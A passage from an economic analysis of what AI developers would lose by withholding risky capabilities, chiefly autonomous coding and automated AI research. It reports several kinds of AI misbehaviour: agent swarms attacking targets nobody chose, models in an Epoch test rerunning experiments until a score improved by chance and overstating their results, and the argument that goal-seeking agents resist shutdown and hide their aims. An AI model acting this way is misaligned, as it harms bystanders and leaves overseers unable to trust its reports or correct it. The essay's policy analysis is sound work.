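Even so, the total effect can't have been large compared with Anthropic's growth. The company's revenue more than doubled in the quarter when the president gave the order, and did so again in the next, although Bove describes it as relying heavily on federal contracts. Government work may have mattered for other reasons, such as the company's relations with its regulators.

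The dispute is better evidence of how much revenue a developer can lose by angering a powerful customer than of how much it loses by withholding a capability. A developer that forbids certain uses can still sell its best model to everyone who accepts the terms, whereas one that withholds a capability loses sales even from customers who would have used it harmlessly. In coding, those customers are probably the great majority.

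## How much revenue depends on the capabilities safety advocates would hold back

Safety advocates tend to worry about the same five capabilities: automated AI research, long autonomous tasks, offensive cyber ability, weapons-relevant biology and manipulation. Coding agents, which bring in billions of dollars, work autonomously and use many of the same skills as AI research. The other three capabilities seem to bring in far less.

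### What advocates want to hold back

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, object mainly to agency, an AI system's ability to pursue goals by acting in the world. They argue that almost any goal gives a system a reason to prevent people from switching it off, and that developers don't yet know how to give a system exactly the goals they intend. The harm such a system could do depends on its skills, such as persuading people to act for it, breaking into computers, helping build better AI, and planning far enough ahead to hide its aims until it was ready. The ability to design bioweapons would make the worst outcomes more severe.

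Their alternative is "Scientist AI", a system that explains and predicts but doesn't act. One part would generate theories to explain data, and another would use those theories to estimate how likely an answer is to be true. A drug company could ask whether a compound is likely to lower blood pressure and get a probability with reasons, but the system wouldn't order the compound or run the trial. It could also check other AI systems by estimating how likely a proposed action is to cause harm and blocking the action if the risk is too high.

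In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) proposes closing the "gates" to AI that is at once smarter than humans, autonomous and general-purpose, and building powerful tools instead. He argues on the essay's website that such limits would still leave room for an enormous AI industry. Whether he is right depends largely on whether a coding agent that works alone overnight counts as a tool.

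Statements from 2026 focus more on AI research. In June, Anthropic said that developers, including itself, should prepare for a coordinated slowdown in case models begin building their own successors, according to *Anthropic warns AI may soon begin recursive self-improvement* (Stokel-Walker, 2026). In July, 1,386 employees of frontier developers signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development. The signatories, who include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, don't ask any company to take a product off the market.

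Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed too. In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he gives two reasons for slowing down. He says AI has started to speed up the development of its own successors. He also cites an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of agents carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He lists bioterrorism among the risks as well.

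In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) would go further, pausing AI research and development as soon as possible and then trying to negotiate an international slowdown.

These proposals would affect revenue in different ways. Bengio and Aguirre want to change what developers build, so their proposals would remove or limit some products. The 2026 statements mostly concern developers' own use of AI to build more AI, which customers don't pay for.

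### How much each capability earns

The table covers Anthropic and OpenAI in the third quarter of 2026, when they earned about $26.8 billion between them. Some categories overlap, so adding them up would count some revenue twice.

| Capability | Quarterly revenue that depends on it | Basis of the estimate | Confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automated AI research | Close to zero in direct sales | Developers mostly use it themselves | Medium |
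| Coding, including long autonomous work | $7.7 billion to $15 billion | Anthropic's usage data, and assumptions about OpenAI's customers | Medium for Anthropic, low for OpenAI |
| Office work by agents | $0.5 billion to $3 billion | Rough guess from early adoption | Low |
| Offensive cyber ability | $0.3 billion to $1.3 billion | Assumed to be 1 to 5 percent of revenue | Very low |
| Weapons-relevant biology | Under $0.3 billion | Assumed to be under 1 percent of revenue | Low |
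| Manipulation | Under $0.3 billion | OpenAI's advertising revenue, as a rough ceiling | Low |

Safety advocates are concerned about agents that work for hours or days without supervision, and no developer reports how much revenue these agents bring in. Advocates wouldn't object to most coding work, because a task like fixing a sales-tax bug doesn't require a dangerous capability.

The spending of the heaviest users allows a rough estimate of the revenue from long unattended coding, assuming that the top 5 percent of Claude Code users at large employers do all of this work and spend $1,500 a month each. They account for 21 percent of Claude Code spending if the other users spend $300 each, and 51 percent if the others spend $75 each. Applying those percentages to all of Anthropic's coding revenue, which is about half its total, suggests that long unattended coding brings in 10 to 25 percent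 of Anthropic's revenue, or $1.8 billion to $4.3 billion a quarter.

The range for offensive cyber ability is little more than a guess, and the true share could be higher because defenders need many of the same skills as attackers. The share for biology is probably lower, because a company that uses Claude to read medical papers doesn't need a model that can help design a pathogen.

No developer sells manipulation as a product, and a meal-kit ad below a recipe is very different from the kind of influence Bengio and colleagues have in mind.

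### A formula for the loss

A simple formula estimates what restraint would cost a developer in one quarter:

loss = R × s × f

R is the developer's revenue, s is the share of that revenue that comes from the capability, and f is the fraction of that share the developer would lose. The examples below use R = $16.8 billion, close to Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The values of s and f are assumptions, although s = 0.5 is the best estimate of coding's share at Anthropic.

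Suppose Anthropic stopped improving its coding models while its rivals kept going, and it lost 60 percent of its coding revenue as a result. The loss would be $16.8 billion × 0.5 × 0.6, or $5.04 billion. If its rivals stopped too, customers would have no better models to switch to, and Anthropic might lose only the 15 percent of coding revenue that would have come from new abilities, or $1.26 billion.

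Holding back a narrow capability would cost far less. If 3 percent of Anthropic's revenue depends on offensive cyber ability and the company would lose half of that share, the loss is $16.8 billion × 0.03 × 0.5, or about $0.25 billion.

The next table varies the capability share over the range that the evidence supports.

| Revenue at stake | s | Loss if rivals advance (f = 0.6) | Loss if rivals hold back (f = 0.15) |
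| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long unattended coding, low estimate | 0.10 | $1.01 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Claude Code at its February 2026 share | 0.18 | $1.81 billion | $0.45 billion |
| All coding, low estimate | 0.35 | $3.53 billion | $0.88 billion |
| All coding, best estimate | 0.50 | $5.04 billion | $1.26 billion |
| All coding, high estimate | 0.65 | $6.55 billion | $1.64 billion |

Under these assumptions, the loss varies by a factor of four depending on what rivals do, but by less than a factor of two because of uncertainty about coding's total share of revenue. Anthropic would therefore have a strong commercial reason not to hold back unless others do too, and that appears to be its position. Mowshowitz reads the prospectus as saying that Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company but won't limit the pace of frontier development on its own.

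Amodei says a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Developers could keep their advantage over one another, but they would still lose some revenue, such as the $1.26 billion in the example.

The fraction lost, f, starts small because customers can fall back on older models while they wait. Suppose 7.5 percent of the remaining coding revenue leaves each month:

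| Time since the developer stopped improving its coding models | f | Quarterly loss, with s = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 month | 0.08 | $0.6 billion |
| 2 months | 0.14 | $1.2 billion |
| 6 months | 0.37 | $3.1 billion |
| 12 months | 0.61 | $5.1 billion |

The 7.5 percent is invented, but several developers have models capable enough to take the business. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Google's Gemini 4 Argon tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on an index of AI capabilities, just behind the leading models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Rivals also keep releasing models while one developer's model is unavailable. Buntz (2026) reports in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* that OpenAI gave trusted partners GPT-5.6 Sol, its strongest coding model at the time, while Fable 5 was unavailable in June.

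Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long an agreement among the leading developers could keep f low. Mantell and Stewart estimate that the best of these models are 6 to 7 months behind the top closed models in cybersecurity. If the gap in coding is similar and the leading developers all stopped improving their models, their customers would have a cheap alternative of equal quality in just over half a year. Lifland thinks that making the risks very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

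The revenue at stake also grows. If Anthropic's revenue would otherwise have doubled over the year, the loss in the last row of the table would be $10.2 billion a quarter. The loss could also compound, because revenue pays for the computing used to train the next models (Todd, 2026, *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*).

The formula leaves out any savings on computing and marketplace fees, and any non-coding business lost when coding customers leave. If Anthropic also lost a tenth of its non-coding revenue, the loss would rise by $0.84 billion.

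### Do coding customers and AI researchers need the same ability?

If customers pay for the same capability that automates AI research, holding it back would hurt a developer's main product. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude to programmers and said in its prospectus that Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the company's code contributions in September 2026.

OpenAI's researchers use GPT-5.6 Sol for much of their work, including debugging training systems and running experiments, according to The Decoder. After getting fairly vague instructions, Sol also independently post-trained Luna, the smaller model that free ChatGPT users get. (Post-training is the later stage of training, which shapes how a model responds to users.)

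The best outside evidence on how much this matters comes from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*).

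These estimates are uncertain. Lorica notes that the speedup could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the method, and falls to 1.4 times if the analysis includes other developers' models. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

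If progress really has doubled, Anthropic's researchers must be getting far more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, who works at METR but not on that project, explains why:

1. A model's capabilities depend on how much computing goes into training it and how efficiently the training uses that computing. If the amount of computing grows at its usual rate, efficiency has to improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace.
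2. Finding ways to improve efficiency takes both researchers' labour and computing for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally, so the pace rises with the square root of labour. Researchers would need to get four times as much done to double the pace, and nine times as much to triple it.
3. Researchers find the easy improvements first, so keeping up the faster pace takes even more work. Cotra's rough guess is that AI now multiplies their labour by about ten.

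Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about twelve times, surprisingly close to Cotra's estimate. But both numbers are rough, and Cotra's depends heavily on the square-root assumption.

A tenfold gain would also require AI to do much more than write code. Kwa, another METR researcher, argued in July 2026 that faster coding doesn't speed up research in proportion. If researchers spend half their time on code and half on choosing experiments and interpreting the results, instant coding would only double their speed. A tenfold gain would require code to have taken up 90 percent of their time.

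Claude writes over 90 percent of Anthropic's code, but that doesn't mean it does 90 percent of the research. Withholding better coding models from everyone, including Anthropic's own staff, would slow AI research and cost Anthropic a lot of revenue. But advocates who want to slow AI research may not need to stop customers from buying coding agents.

### Can a developer sell coding and hold back AI research?

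A developer could try this in three main ways: training models to be good at one and not the other, limiting who can use certain abilities, or limiting how its own staff use the models.

A test by the research group Epoch AI suggests that coding and research ability are at least partly separate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to invent a post-training technique. Each model had 3,000 hours on graphics chips and no internet access. The target was the improvement achieved by a recent human method, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper that introduced this method.

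On a generous assessment, Sol's method achieved 35 percent of the human method's improvement, or 15 percent after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Sol seems to have copied existing techniques. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance at all. Both models also reran almost identical experiments until they got a better score by chance, and their write-ups overstated their results.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training but still didn't match its results. They seemed to have trouble carrying out the idea, even though they no longer had to come up with it.

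All four models are very good at commercial coding, so a model can earn a lot from programmers even if it can't complete a research project alone. This is consistent with METR's finding, because such a model can still make human researchers much faster. The test covered only one task, and the gap may not last. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, November 2026) reported that the abilities of public models are also getting harder to measure.

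It's less clear that developers could preserve the gap through training. They could leave machine-learning research out of the training tasks, but general programming and debugging skills would still help a model do that research. Scientist AI is a more thorough solution, but a developer that sold only Scientist AI would give up its coding agents. Bengio and colleagues also suggest restricting agents to a narrow field, a short planning horizon or a limited set of actions. Such an agent could probably still fix the sales-tax bug, so this approach would preserve more revenue than selling only Scientist AI.

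Access limits work best when the danger comes from customers. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public in April 2026 but reserved its riskier cyber abilities for vetted users, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals*. The model could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours. Anthropic later sold Fable and Mythos in a similar way. Most customers lose little under these limits because they don't need to attack a network or design a pathogen.

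The most important user of AI research capabilities, though, is the developer itself. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, stresses that the acceleration in AI R&D is clearest when the data include internal models that the public can't use. A limit on sales wouldn't affect those models.

Limits on internal use are a better fit. Anthropic began experimenting with one at the end of November, when Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use it for research to improve future models. Amodei also proposes a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days for all frontier developers. Neither rule would stop a developer from selling the new model during the wait, so s would be close to zero at first.

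A limit on the computing that developers use for AI research, which Lifland favours, would also not affect most customers. The heaviest users among OpenAI's researchers use more than $7,000 of tokens a day at API prices, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI*. Over a month of working days, that is about 90 times what the heaviest Claude Code users spend. A limit could therefore slow research a great deal without affecting an ordinary programmer's work.

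The cost of these limits would come later, through slower progress. Lifland has modelled the delays, although he stresses that the results are very uncertain:

| Restraint | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 60 to 90 day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

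Suppose Anthropic's revenue grows by 10 percent a month and all of that growth comes from better models. A two-month delay in its models would then reduce revenue by 17 percent, or $2.9 billion a quarter. A two-week delay would reduce it by about 4 percent, or $0.7 billion a quarter. These estimates are high because some growth comes from customers giving existing models to more of their staff. The loss would be smaller still if rivals had to wait too.

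Critics say the 14-day wait is too short to help much. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers a case in which reaching an extreme level of capability takes six more generations of Claude. The waits would then total only 84 days.

A developer can hold back AI research without taking its coding agent off the market. Anthropic's restraint costs it little, partly because it is so mild. A stronger version would cost more, particularly if rivals carried on, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether the developer was complying. Amodei has proposed placing independent evaluators inside each company to help with that.

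### Developers with other sources of income

Google and Meta earn most of their money from advertising, and SpaceX has its rocket and satellite businesses, so losing a few billion dollars of AI revenue would hurt them much less than it would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI. Investors' money can also help cover a loss. Anthropic's $132 billion of cash would cover a loss of $5.04 billion a quarter for more than six years if it spent the money on nothing else.

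But it owes more than half that amount for computing and other commitments due within a year. Anthropic's revenue also now pays for computing that investors used to fund. In early 2025 the company earned about 40 cents for every dollar it spent on computing and infrastructure, and by the second quarter of 2026 it earned $2.08, according to Lorica. A large loss of sales would therefore leave investors to fund more of that computing again.

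A company with other income can more easily afford to hold back capabilities, but it can also more easily keep competing at a loss. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (June 2026) warned that Anthropic's lead could be short-lived, particularly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for AI expansion. A rival with that much money could keep improving its models and cutting prices, which would increase Anthropic's loss from holding back.

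SpaceX has another reason to want the industry to grow. According to Augment, SpaceX's filing revealed that Anthropic had agreed to pay xAI, SpaceX's AI business, $1.25 billion a month for computing, or $15 billion a year. If restraint reduced Anthropic's need for computing, SpaceX could eventually lose some of that income even if its own models sold well.

According to Patience, investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, when its run-rate revenue was $47 billion. At that ratio of about 20 to 1, a lasting loss of $5.04 billion a quarter would lower Anthropic's value by about $400 billion. The drop could be larger, because investors would probably pay a lower multiple for a company that was growing more slowly. Shareholders of Google, Meta and SpaceX also expect a return on those companies' AI spending.

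But investors seem to accept some kinds of restraint. *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading on the day the company announced the 14-day wait and a delay of at least six weeks in pretraining its next model. Investors may have thought the measures too small to matter, or hoped that a law would slow Anthropic's rivals too. The rise may also have been a recovery, since the shares had fallen below their offering price the week before.

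Anthropic's directors have more freedom than most to disappoint shareholders. The company is a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its public benefit purpose and the interests of people its conduct affects, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Its founders also control 50.1 percent of the vote on most matters. Amodei says Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its commercial lead for its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says it sometimes does and sometimes doesn't.

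Shareholders therefore can't easily force Anthropic to release a capability. But they can sell their shares or refuse to buy new ones, which would make it harder for Anthropic to pay for the computing it has already ordered.
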